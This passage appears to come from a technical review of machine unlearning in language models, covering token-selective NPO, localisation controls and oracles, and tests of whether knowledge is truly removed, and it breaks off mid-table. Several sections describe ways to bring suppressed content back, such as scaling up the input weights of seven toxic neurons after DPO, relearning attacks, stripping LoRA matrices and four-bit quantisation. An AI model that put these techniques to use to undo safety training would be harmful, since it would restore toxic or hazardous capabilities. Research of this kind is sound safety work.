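Training on fewer tokens improved both preservation and forgetting. If it had preserved more only because it changed the model less, forgetting should have become worse. Performance declined again when Wu and Zhou selected more tokens, up to 60%, which also suggests that training on many of the tokens mostly does damage.

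Weighted ascent is an older method that multiplies each token's gradient by a power of the token's current probability. With a power of one, the gradient for a token with probability 0.001 shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Like NPO, the method weakens updates as probability falls, but it does so separately for each token. On Llama 2, switching from NPO to weighted ascent raised the retain score by 0.17, and also selecting tokens added only another 0.04. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighting by probability. Token selection helped more on the newer Qwen3 8B, where it raised weighted ascent's retain score from 0.576 to 0.686.

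The gains were smaller on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, NPO lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.1% to 34.7%, and selecting tokens lowered it a little further, to 32.8%. The main improvement was that the model kept more of its general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 57.9% to 54.8% with NPO, but only to 56.9% with selection.

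A token scores high if it depends on the prompt, whether or not it is wrong. In the explanation of John's journey, a correct remark about his tickets would depend on the prompt as much as the mistaken "race track" does. TokenUnlearn is therefore better suited to removing information entirely than to correcting answers that are only partly wrong. ALLO's comparison with a corrected answer makes more sense for partly wrong answers.

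### Garbled text and rephrased answers

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what Llama 3.2 1B writes after unlearning 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They found two failures that had counted as successes under the usual scores.

After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The model now assigned the original answer a probability of zero, and its output shared no words with that answer, so the automatic scores were perfect.

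The failure after NPO was harder to notice. The model had learned that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning lowered the probability of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's output from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model still gave the same fact in different words, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

Fan and colleagues' MUSE results show a similar gap on a larger scale. Unlearning news articles with NPO cut the score for reproducing their text word for word from 58.3 to 2.5, but lowered the score for answering questions about them only from 62.9 to 56.9. A model that had never seen the articles scored 33.3 on the questions. SimNPO reduced the question score further, to 44.8, but it also removed much more of the wording than of the knowledge.

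Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that the punished answer loses goes to other answers, mostly those that were already likely. In a well-trained model, these are often paraphrases. Suppose the model can give only three answers. The original sentence about English has a probability of 0.90, a paraphrase has 0.08, and an answer naming another language has 0.02. If unlearning lowers the original to 0.10 and the other two grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to 0.72. The original answer is now nine times less likely, but the chance that the model reveals the right language falls only from 98% to 82%.

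The gradient makes the shift more uneven. For any token $j$ other than the punished token $y$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j,$$

so a step of ascent raises the score of each competing token in proportion to its probability. If the three answers were single tokens, the score of the paraphrase would rise four times as fast as that of the other language. NPO scales the whole gradient by one factor, so it slows this shift without changing its direction. In a real model, paraphrases also depend on many of the same weights as the punished answer and may fall with it. How much of the probability escapes is therefore something to measure in each case.

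Squeezing may also partly explain why OPT-1.3B kept writing harmful text when its loss on the harmful examples was above 60. That loss measures only the exact responses in the training set, and the model could still produce many others.

To catch both failures, Li and colleagues had a language model rate the outputs for naturalness and for how much they differed from the original answers. Their method penalises the model's most likely alternatives along with the original response. One version, BS-T, spreads the penalty at each position over the token in the negative response and the tokens currently most likely under the model. The other, BS-S, samples whole responses that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set. In the example, both would penalise the paraphrase as it became more likely. Li and colleagues report a better balance of forgetting and retention than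 earlier methods achieved on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

This remedy makes sense for private details and harmful instructions, where a paraphrase is as bad as the original. For mistakes, the shift to another answer can help, since making "race track" less likely may be enough to get the model to answer "train station". Also suppressing the model's most confident alternatives would make the correct answer less likely too, unless someone first checked which alternatives were wrong.

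## Testing whether the chosen location made a difference

A localised method may make unwanted responses rarer even if its choice of weights made no difference. The same loss might have worked on any weights, or training any small set of them might have been enough to limit the damage. Researchers test this by applying the same training to other sets of weights and comparing the results. The strictest comparisons so far concern facts, because researchers can decide in advance which weights a model will use to store a new fact. When they varied only the location, training the weights that stored the fact gave no better balance between forgetting and retention than training others. The choice of weights may still affect how easily the fact comes back.

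### What a chosen location has to beat

The most important control is to train a random set of weights of the same size. If this works as well as training the weights selected by score, the score didn't help, and any advantage over ordinary training comes from changing fewer weights. Selecting weights by score easily outperforms selecting them at random when researchers delete the weights, as in the pruning studies, but much less easily when they train them.

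Some studies, including Chen and colleagues' work on ALLO, use the weights least related to the responses instead of a random set of the same size, but this is a weaker control. A separate comparison with training all the weights tests whether restricting the update was worthwhile, because a method can outperform training on a random set and still do worse than ordinary training.

The last control is an oracle, which trains exactly the weights that hold the knowledge. No practical method can do this, but the oracle shows how much a perfect search for the storage location could help. If the oracle does no better than training random weights, a more accurate search will not help.

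Such comparisons are only fair if each set of weights gets suitable settings, because a learning rate that works for a billion weights may barely affect the model when only a million can change. The stopping point matters too, since nearly any method can forget more by doing more damage. Lee and colleagues deal with this by blending the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_1$:

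$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and measure extraction strength, the share of each answer that the blended model can still complete. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, the extraction strength is 0.8. The method's score is the area under the curve of forgetting against retention for all the blends. A score of 1 would mean complete forgetting without any loss elsewhere.

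### Why one score cannot confirm another

Boglioni and colleagues point out that, without an oracle, it is circular to check a new score against an established attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. Two methods that pick 80% of the same weights could both be wrong in the same way. For instance, two scores based on gradients would both tend to favour weights that handle the format of an answer.

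A 2024 study by Chang, Thomason and Jia, cited by Boglioni and colleagues, provides evidence for this kind of shared error. It found that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised passages. Neurons that many passages share cannot be where the model stores one particular passage. A successful edit doesn't confirm the location either, because edits can succeed in many places, as Hase and colleagues found for single facts.

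Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the storage location before the model sees the data. They train only selected weights on the new facts, so they know where the facts are without using a score. But nobody trains real models this way, so facts learned in ordinary training may be more spread out.

### An oracle that does not help

Lee and colleagues first tested three existing localisation methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Each method ranked neurons by how relevant their output weights seemed to be to the authors the model should forget. One used the size of the neuron's activation. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, used gradients from both the forget set and the retain set. Lee and colleagues then applied NPO to the output weights of either the top-ranked tenth of neurons or a random tenth.

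In Llama 3.1 8B, random neurons scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo 2 7B, random neurons led by more, with 0.582 against 0.542 for the best of the three. The original version of WAGLE ranks individual weights and trains the top 80%, so Lee and colleagues also tested that version. It scored 0.532, and a random 80% scored 0.536. This comparison was unlikely to show a large difference, because a random 80% of the weights contains about 80% of those WAGLE chose.

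These results could mean that all three methods select the wrong location. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues used an oracle. They fine-tuned a model on the authors it should keep, then taught it the remaining authors by changing only the output weights of a random tenth of the neurons. Finally, they unlearned those remaining authors with four different losses, training either the same tenth or another random tenth. The table shows the average scores over five random seeds.

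| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, oracle | OLMo 2 7B, random | OLMo 2 7B, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

DPO here trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the original answer. RMU pushes the model's hidden states towards a fixed random direction when it processes text about the forgotten authors. The oracle and the random neurons differ by at most 0.007, while the choice of loss changes the score by up to 0.2. Lee and colleagues also used a second measure. Across all 16 comparisons, the oracle did better in nine and the random neurons in seven, with no statistically significant differences. The result was similar for invented phone numbers and email addresses, where the oracle scored 0.482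 and random neurons 0.473.

The second measure is TOFU's forget quality at the point where general ability has fallen to 95% of its original level. The values run from about −14 to −9, so they must be logarithms of the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 would be about −3 or higher on that scale, so none of the models came close to what TOFU counts as meaningful forgetting while they kept that much ability. The finding that location makes no difference on this measure therefore applies only to partial forgetting.

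Lee and colleagues conclude that the set of parameters that must change for effective unlearning "is not strictly determined". Because the losses depend only on the model's final output, they might give the oracle no chance to use its advantage. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained each MLP layer to match its output in the model that had never learned the authors. The random neurons could reproduce these outputs about as well as the neurons that held the facts.

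This is possible because an MLP layer adds up the contributions of many neurons, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. Suppose that neuron 1 has learned to add a vector $d$ that carries a fact. On the prompts used for unlearning, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0.5. Subtracting $2d$ from the output weights of neuron 2 removes the fact from the layer's output:

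$$1 \cdot d + 0.5 \cdot (-2d) = 0.$$

But neuron 1 has not changed. If someone rephrases the question so that neuron 2 has an activation of only 0.1, the output contains $0.8d$ and the fact is back. Further training that disturbs neuron 2 could have the same effect. Testing only the answers to familiar prompts cannot distinguish this kind of cancellation from removal, and the main scores of Lee and colleagues come from such tests.

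### Personal details in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues designed LACUNA, a set of models and data from July 2026, to test for this difference. They continued pretraining a 1B and a 7B model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, a random 5% of those available. Unlearning should remove the details of people in three groups, which are in a known 15% of the weights, and keep the details of people in the other three.

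Groups of 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for either model to memorise a usable number of details. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, disrupted harmful output by pruning about 0.0005% of a model's weights. The two figures concern different kinds of content, but they illustrate that storing information can take far more weights than disrupting its use.

After unlearning, each weight gets a score for how much it changed, or for how far it moved back towards its value before the model learned the personal data. Localisation precision is the probability that a random weight from the known 15% scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so chance would give 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and report the highest precision for each unlearning method, so a low figure is unlikely to be due to a poor choice of score.

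The table shows the results for email addresses. A match is the share of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly. The oracle trains only the known 15%, using GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain term).

| Method | Precision, 1B | Forget-set match, 1B | Retain-set match, 1B | Forget-set match, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
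| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The oracle's precision is high by design because it can change only the right weights. SimNPO made the model forget most of the details even though its precision was barely above chance. It even made the model forget more of the phone numbers than the oracle did, with a match of 1.7% against 6.3% on the 1B model. Getting a model to stop giving the answers evidently doesn't require targeting the weights that store them, which agrees with the result from Lee and colleagues.

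In the 7B model, SimNPO lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, depending on the type of detail, while the oracle lost far fewer. MemFlex lost as few as the oracle with a precision of 0.5, so avoiding this damage to general ability does not require precision. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the right tokens first for the details it was supposed to keep, but the probability of the full answer fell to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

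The forget and retain sets also contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and driver's licence numbers in the other. Boglioni and colleagues separated the kinds because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same one. A model could therefore do well by no longer giving out any email addresses, without forgetting particular people.

The strongest argument in LACUNA for choosing the right location comes from its test of whether forgotten details resurface. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the unlearned models on the details of other invented people, then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted how many had a detail leak at least once. For email addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share, SimNPO much less, and the oracle least. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. For phone numbers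 in the 7B model, MemFlex leaked nothing despite its chance-level precision, and Boglioni and colleagues do not explain why.

SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details are harder to forget, whatever the method. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall, but they caution that their attack may be too weak for the larger model.

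SimNPO trains all the weights with one loss, while the oracle trains 15% of them with another, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of location. The comparison lacks a control that trains a random 15% of the weights with GradDiff. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control but did not test whether the facts would resurface after further training. An experiment that did both would show whether targeting the storage location makes unlearning harder to reverse, which is plausible for email addresses but not established.

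### When the storage location is the wrong place to train

Even if a search for the storage location succeeds, training might work better somewhere else. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They taught the model invented facts either by changing its own weights or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it.

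They then built a score to detect which route had stored a fact. It separated the two routes with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Next, they used NPO to unlearn 36 facts, once through LoRA and once through the model's own weights, training about six million parameters each time. They judged the results by how much the model forgot minus how much it was damaged. Training where the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the 36 facts.

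The better method matched the storage location for 17 of the 36 facts, about as often as chance, because LoRA gave the better result for 35 of them. If half the facts were in LoRA and half in the model's own weights, a method that is nearly always better would match the location about half the time. The count would be exactly 17 if the one exception was a fact stored in LoRA. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA was the better tool wherever the fact was stored. Because it compares two kinds of parameter, it gives little evidence about whether knowing the location would help someone choose among weights of the same kind.

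The result still makes the general point that storage and the best place to update can come apart. For the second of these, Qian and colleagues propose an intervention score, which predicts what an unlearning step would do if it could change only one group of weights. In their main experiments, a group is the output weights of one neuron. Let $u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, so that a small step moves the weights by $-\eta u$, and let $g_q$ be the gradient of a test loss $q$. The predicted effect of changing only group $k$ is

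$$e_{k,q} = -\langle g_{q}, u \rangle_k,$$

where the product covers only the weights in the group. Qian and colleagues calculate this for four kinds of text: the forget set ($F$), the retain set ($R$), other abilities that need protection ($P$) and neutral text ($N$). They arrange the signs so that a positive value means forgetting for $F$ and damage for $R$ and $P$. The score is

$$s_k = \frac{e_{k,F} - \max(e_{k,R},\, e_{k,P},\, 0)}{|e_{k,N}| + \epsilon}.$$

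A group therefore scores well if changing it would cause a lot of forgetting, do little damage, and not disturb the model's output in general. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The toy model of John's destination shows how the intervention score differs from a score for removing weights. The answer depends on $a \times b + c$, where $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = -1$. A step that lowers this sum has predicted effects of 1 for $a$, 4 for $b$ and 1 for $c$, which are the squared gradients. Other questions about racing depend only on $a \times b$, so the predicted damage to them is 1, 4 and 0. Subtracting the damage from the effects leaves 0, 0 and 1, so the intervention score selects $c$, whereas the removal score selected $a$ and $b$.

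The advantage over random selection varied widely. On questions derived from TOFU, the full method beat random neurons by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. Random neurons did better than seven of the nine other selection methods, including one based on storage. These margins combine results from separate sets of runs, so the smallest ones mean little, but they agree with what Lee and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

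On LACUNA's 7B model, random neurons ranked last of ten selection methods with SimNPO and next to last with NPO. This ranking cannot be evidence that finding the storage location helps, because no choice of neurons can target that location much better than another. LACUNA scatters the personal details over individual weights at random. Except in the last two layers, which hold none of these details, about 15% of any neuron's output weights belong to the forget groups. The better methods must have found neurons that were easier to use for unlearning.

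Which neurons to update depends on the loss. Qian and colleagues used their score to choose equal numbers of neurons for NPO and SimNPO, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. One of the other selection methods ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. With GradDiff, five existing methods had better averages than theirs over all four types of personal detail, mostly because of birth cities. Without birth cities, their method led by a tiny margin, but the order reversed when they repeated the runs with new random seeds. The best place to update therefore depends on the knowledge, the loss and the data together, and may not be a stable location in the model.

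### Do the two oracle results conflict?

LACUNA's oracle did well by training the storage location, while Qian and colleagues found that training a different location usually worked better for facts stored in the model's own weights. These results are compatible, because a good place to train need not be the best one. Qian and colleagues also measured forgetting and damage right after unlearning, whereas the oracle's clearest advantage in LACUNA appeared only after further training.

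Suppose a model holds a fact in its own weights, and a developer unlearns it by training LoRA alone. The model may stop giving the answer, with little damage to anything else. But the original weights are unchanged, so anyone who can remove LoRA's two thin matrices gets the fact back in full. This is a risk mainly for developers who publish their models' weights. If they merge the LoRA matrices into the model first, the fact becomes harder to restore, but whether it would survive further training is an open question that Qian and colleagues did not test.

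### Targeting the lookup of a fact

The best evidence for localisation comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, which trains the MLP layers where the model looks up a fact. Besides the editing experiments, the study made Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives accuracy on questions about those players, in the original format and as multiple choice, followed by MMLU scores, which measure general ability.

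| Weights trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of causal tracing. With both methods, the models learned to avoid the answer in one format but still gave it in another. This is good evidence that choosing the wrong location can do real harm, but weaker evidence that choosing the right one helps, because on multiple choice, training all the weights came within nine points of training the lookup layers.

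Unlearning with randomly chosen weights removed hardly any knowledge, even in the format used for training. The study reused the settings tuned for causal tracing, so the learning rate may have been too low for the random weights. The multiple-choice test is also flawed, because the options were always football, baseball, basketball and golf, and the correct answer for these players was always basketball. A model that has forgotten the players should guess correctly 25% of the time, and scores below that suggest it has learned to avoid the word "basketball".

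A separate experiment avoids this problem by giving individual athletes a new sport, so the right answer varies. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of their original accuracy when causal tracing had chosen the weights, but only about 20% when the lookup layers had been used. According to the study's appendix, however, several simpler baselines were competitive, including training all the weights and training random ones. The clearest advantage is still the multiple-choice result for edited facts.

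The researchers also ran their sport classifiers on the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Their accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup layers, though in Gemma 2 9B training all the weights reduced it about as much. This fits the idea that an edit can stop a model from giving an answer while leaving the knowledge in earlier layers. But the lookup layers are a broad location. For 16 facts from CounterFact, they contained more than a billion weights in one model.

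### Sorting components by what they are needed for

*CLUE* argues that other localisation methods find weights that matter without separating those that matter for the bad responses from those that also support useful abilities. It first searches for two circuits, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that can reproduce what the model does on a dataset. Each component is a whole weight matrix from an attention or MLP layer, although the paper calls it a neuron.

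The next step turns both circuits into logic. Suppose that the harmful output appears if component $A$ or component $B$ is active, and that the useful output needs both $B$ and $C$. The method looks for an assignment in which the harmful output is off and the useful one is on:

$$\neg(A \lor B) \;\land\; (B \land C).$$

The harmful part requires $A$ and $B$ to be off, while the useful part requires $B$ and $C$ to be on. So $A$ is safe to change, $C$ should stay the same, and the requirements for $B$ conflict. A standard logic solver sorts the whole model's components this way. Training then changes components like $A$ using only the forgetting loss, and components like $B$ using both the forgetting and retain losses.

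Unlike most of the evidence on location, the tests include a behaviour, the toxic responses of Llama 2 7B to inappropriate prompts. Forgetting is measured by the error rate on the forget set, which was 29% before unlearning. When the methods also had to preserve performance on a test of pronoun understanding, the error rate rose to 72% with CLUE, 66% with WAGLE and 63% with the same loss applied to all weights. Accuracy on the pronoun test was 96% with CLUE, 75% with WAGLE and 36% after training all weights. The original model scored only 84%, so CLUE had partly trained the model on that test. On a set of unrelated tasks, accuracy fell from 66% to 46% with CLUE, which is a serious decline, though no other method did better.

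An ablation on knowledge about cyberattacks suggests that the choice of location helped the model keep useful abilities but hardly affected how much it forgot. When the second stage of training could change every weight instead of only the components in conflict, accuracy on the retained task fell by 26 points, while the forgetting score fell by only half a point. The main experiments don't include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen components, so the protection could also come from changing less of the model, though CLUE still changed about 55% to 58% of the parameters.

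Which components count as safe to change also depends heavily on the task the model should keep. For toxic responses, 13.5% of the components were safe to change when that task was the pronoun test, but only 0.4% when it was logic. Most of the components involved in toxic responses were therefore also involved in something useful.

### Entanglement as an alternative explanation

If the overlap between bad and useful knowledge causes the damage, bad knowledge should be easier to remove from a model with less overlap, whether or not anyone knows where that knowledge is. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, aiming to vary how much the models' internal representations of biology overlap with those of other subjects.

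To do this, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. During the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, articles on biology could change only these reserved weights, and the model had to work without them on some other articles. By three measures, biology became more separate from other subjects as this share of training increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

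Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology with three standard methods, without specifying which weights they had reserved. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With weighted ascent and RMU, unlearning did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in the model with ordinary training. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their starting values, the damage was about 1.3 times smaller in the most separated models, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

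This supports the view that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. However, the training procedure also concentrated biology knowledge in a few weights by design, and it may have changed the models in other ways. Gradient updates might change such concentrated knowledge more easily, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of entanglement from that of location. It does show that if developers prepare for unlearning during training, they can make it less damaging without searching for the right weights.

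### Facts and behaviour

All the experiments here with a known storage location concern facts. Lee and colleagues used invented authors and personal records, Boglioni and colleagues used personal details, and Qian and colleagues used invented facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* also concerns facts, while Wybitul and colleagues removed a whole field of knowledge. Only *CLUE* includes bad behaviour, and its main comparisons have neither an oracle nor a random control. For behaviour, the best controls are still the random sets in the pruning studies.

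The results for facts may not carry over to harmful behaviour. In the pruning experiments, harmful behaviour was easier to separate from general ability than factual recall was, so choosing the right weights may matter more for harm than for facts or ordinary mistakes.

A direct test would be to train a bad behaviour into known weights, then unlearn it either there or in an equal number of random weights, using the same loss and testing for relearning afterwards. But a behaviour can also depend on weights outside the ones where it was trained. In the toy model, the wrong answer needed $b$ as well as the storage location $a$. A model trained to give harmful instructions through a small set of weights would also rely on knowledge of chemistry or computers already stored elsewhere. An oracle for the behaviour would locate only what the training added, so the experimenters would have to decide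 beforehand whether they wanted to remove that or the older knowledge.

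## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model can stop giving a negative response and still keep whatever produced it. In the toy model of John's journey, lowering the weight for "tickets" to −3 corrected the answer, but the racing association kept its full strength. Asking the model again where John is going would not reveal this. Researchers therefore rephrase the question, inspect the weights, compress the model, or train it a little more to see whether the knowledge returns. These tests are listed in rough order of strength.

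Since a retrained model is rarely available for comparison, the tests are better at showing that knowledge remains than that it is gone. A model may pass because the test was too weak, or because unlearning has damaged it so badly that it cannot answer anything.

### Rephrased questions

The quickest check is to ask for the same information in different words. Li and colleagues did this and found that a model still named an author's language after NPO.

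Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, use a score that allows for rewording. It compares a paraphrase $\hat a$ of the correct answer with $n$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde a_i$:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\tilde a_i \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a_i|}}.$$

The exponents adjust for answer length. If the tokens of the correct answer have a typical probability of 0.3 and those of the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 counts as recall. An unlearned model doesn't have to fall below 1 on every fact to pass, because even a model retrained without a given article could predict some facts that appeared only there, presumably from related articles. Where a retrained model exists, the unlearned model passes if it matches that model.

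A harder test automatically searches for prompts that make the model reproduce a passage it was supposed to forget. A long enough prompt could contain most of the passage, so Ghosal and colleagues divide the length of the recovered text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A 60-token passage from a 10-token prompt scores 6, which suggests that the model supplied most of the content.

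Failing either test is strong evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Passing shows only that the knowledge did not appear in response to the prompts tried, and a model that refuses every question or writes nonsense would also pass.

### Looking for concepts in the weights

Inspecting a model's parameters for remaining knowledge avoids having to find a prompt that elicits it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called ConceptVectors. A concept vector is the set of output weights of one MLP neuron that clearly promotes words about one subject, such as "Hog", "Row" and "wand" for Harry Potter.

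Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 MLP neurons. Like Geva and colleagues, Hong and colleagues converted each neuron's vector of output weights into token scores. They discarded 30% of the neurons in each layer based on average score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the remaining neurons' top 200 tokens expressed a concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers changed substantially for its concept and stayed similar for five others. This left 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

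The test compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The overlap is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 198 tokens stay the same, the overlap is 198/202, or 0.98. The table gives results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The last two columns compare answers with the original model's, with 1 meaning identical wording.

| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
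|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, maximum-entropy version | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct ablation | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

GradDiff, DPO and NPO greatly changed the model's answers, including those about other concepts, but left the concept vectors almost intact. In OLMo, the overlap for these methods was slightly lower, between 0.959 and 0.971.

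Direct ablation damages the concept vector, so its low overlap is by design. The ablation's effect on the model's answers is more informative. Changing one vector, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, substantially altered answers about the concept and barely changed other answers. Yet those answers about the concept stayed closer to the originals than after any other method, so most of these vectors hold only part of the model's knowledge of the concept.

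Hong and colleagues also tested whether the surviving vectors help adversarial prompts succeed. On ordinary questions, the average activation of ten selected concept vectors was 2.50 in the original Llama model and 1.42 after DPO. One automated attack raised it by about the same amount in both models, to 4.02 in the original and 2.92 after DPO. Hong and colleagues conclude that such attacks work by reactivating suppressed knowledge, but the increase is not specific to undoing DPO.

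Ablation gives better evidence that the vectors matter. With the vectors for those ten concepts ablated, hand-written attack prompts recovered almost none of Llama's original answers, while its answers on other concepts stayed mostly the same. Hong and colleagues chose the ten because the vectors for these concepts were especially specific, so the result may not hold for concepts that are more spread out.

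If a concept vector survives unlearning, the model still has a part that can express the concept, even if ordinary questions no longer activate it. Even if the vector changes, other copies of the knowledge may remain in attention layers or unidentified neurons. The method also works only for concepts with a recognisable vocabulary, so a mistake in reasoning, such as John's race track, probably has no vector to inspect.

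### How DPO leaves toxic components in place

A well-known case of suppression without removal concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden states of GPT-2 medium. They selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

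DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The output weights of the toxic neurons hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original values. But the neurons activated less, because small changes across earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the patterns that trigger these neurons.

Suppose a toxic neuron's weighted input is 2 on some prompt. If DPO shifts the residual stream so that this input falls to 0.2, the neuron adds very little to the output. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by ten brings the weighted input back to 2. When Lee, Bai and colleagues scaled up the input weights of just seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score returned to 0.458 with almost no change in perplexity. DPO had therefore bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

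Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the weights barely change but show that avoiding toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and 2% to 3% in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Doing the same for every neuron that DPO had shifted away from toxicity reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and exceeded the full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral. But these neurons make up just over half of all MLP neurons, so they barely narrow down where the effect occurs, and DPO seems to work through many small shifts.

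A model trained with DPO may therefore still contain the unaligned knowledge, even if it rarely produces the negative responses. The same applies to ALLO, which ends with a DPO stage. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a different use for the same pairs of responses. A discriminator classifies tokens as toxic or harmless from the model's internal representations, and training removes the features that make this possible.

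### Compression to four bits

Developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If the steps are evenly spaced, as in the formula in *QUAIL* (2026), a weight $w$ becomes

$$m + s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w - m}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $m$ is the smallest weight. Let $s = 0.1$ and $m = 0$. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.42, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. The compressed model may then give the forgotten answer again.

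Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this is likely whenever unlearning changes all the weights. Suppose training moves $n$ weights by $\delta$ each, and the loss on retained text may rise by at most $\epsilon$. If $F$ measures how sensitive that loss is to an average weight, the damage is about $\tfrac{1}{2} n F \delta^2$, and so

$$\delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{nF}}.$$

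For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that the change per weight is limited to about 0.0000022. The smallest step in a common four-bit format is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times as large. Training fewer weights allows larger changes to each, but by this estimate the changes would reach the step size only if training updated less than 0.001% of the model's weights.

However, this argument fails for weights next to a rounding boundary. In the example above, a change from 0.451 to 0.449 lowers the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.4, which is 50 times the original change. If updates are 1/380 of a step, about one weight in 380 crosses a boundary, and its rounded value changes by about 380 times as much as training changed the weight. Over billions of weights, rounding may therefore preserve the average change even though it erases nearly every individual one.

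The results are accordingly mixed. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Before compression | After compression | MMLU before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
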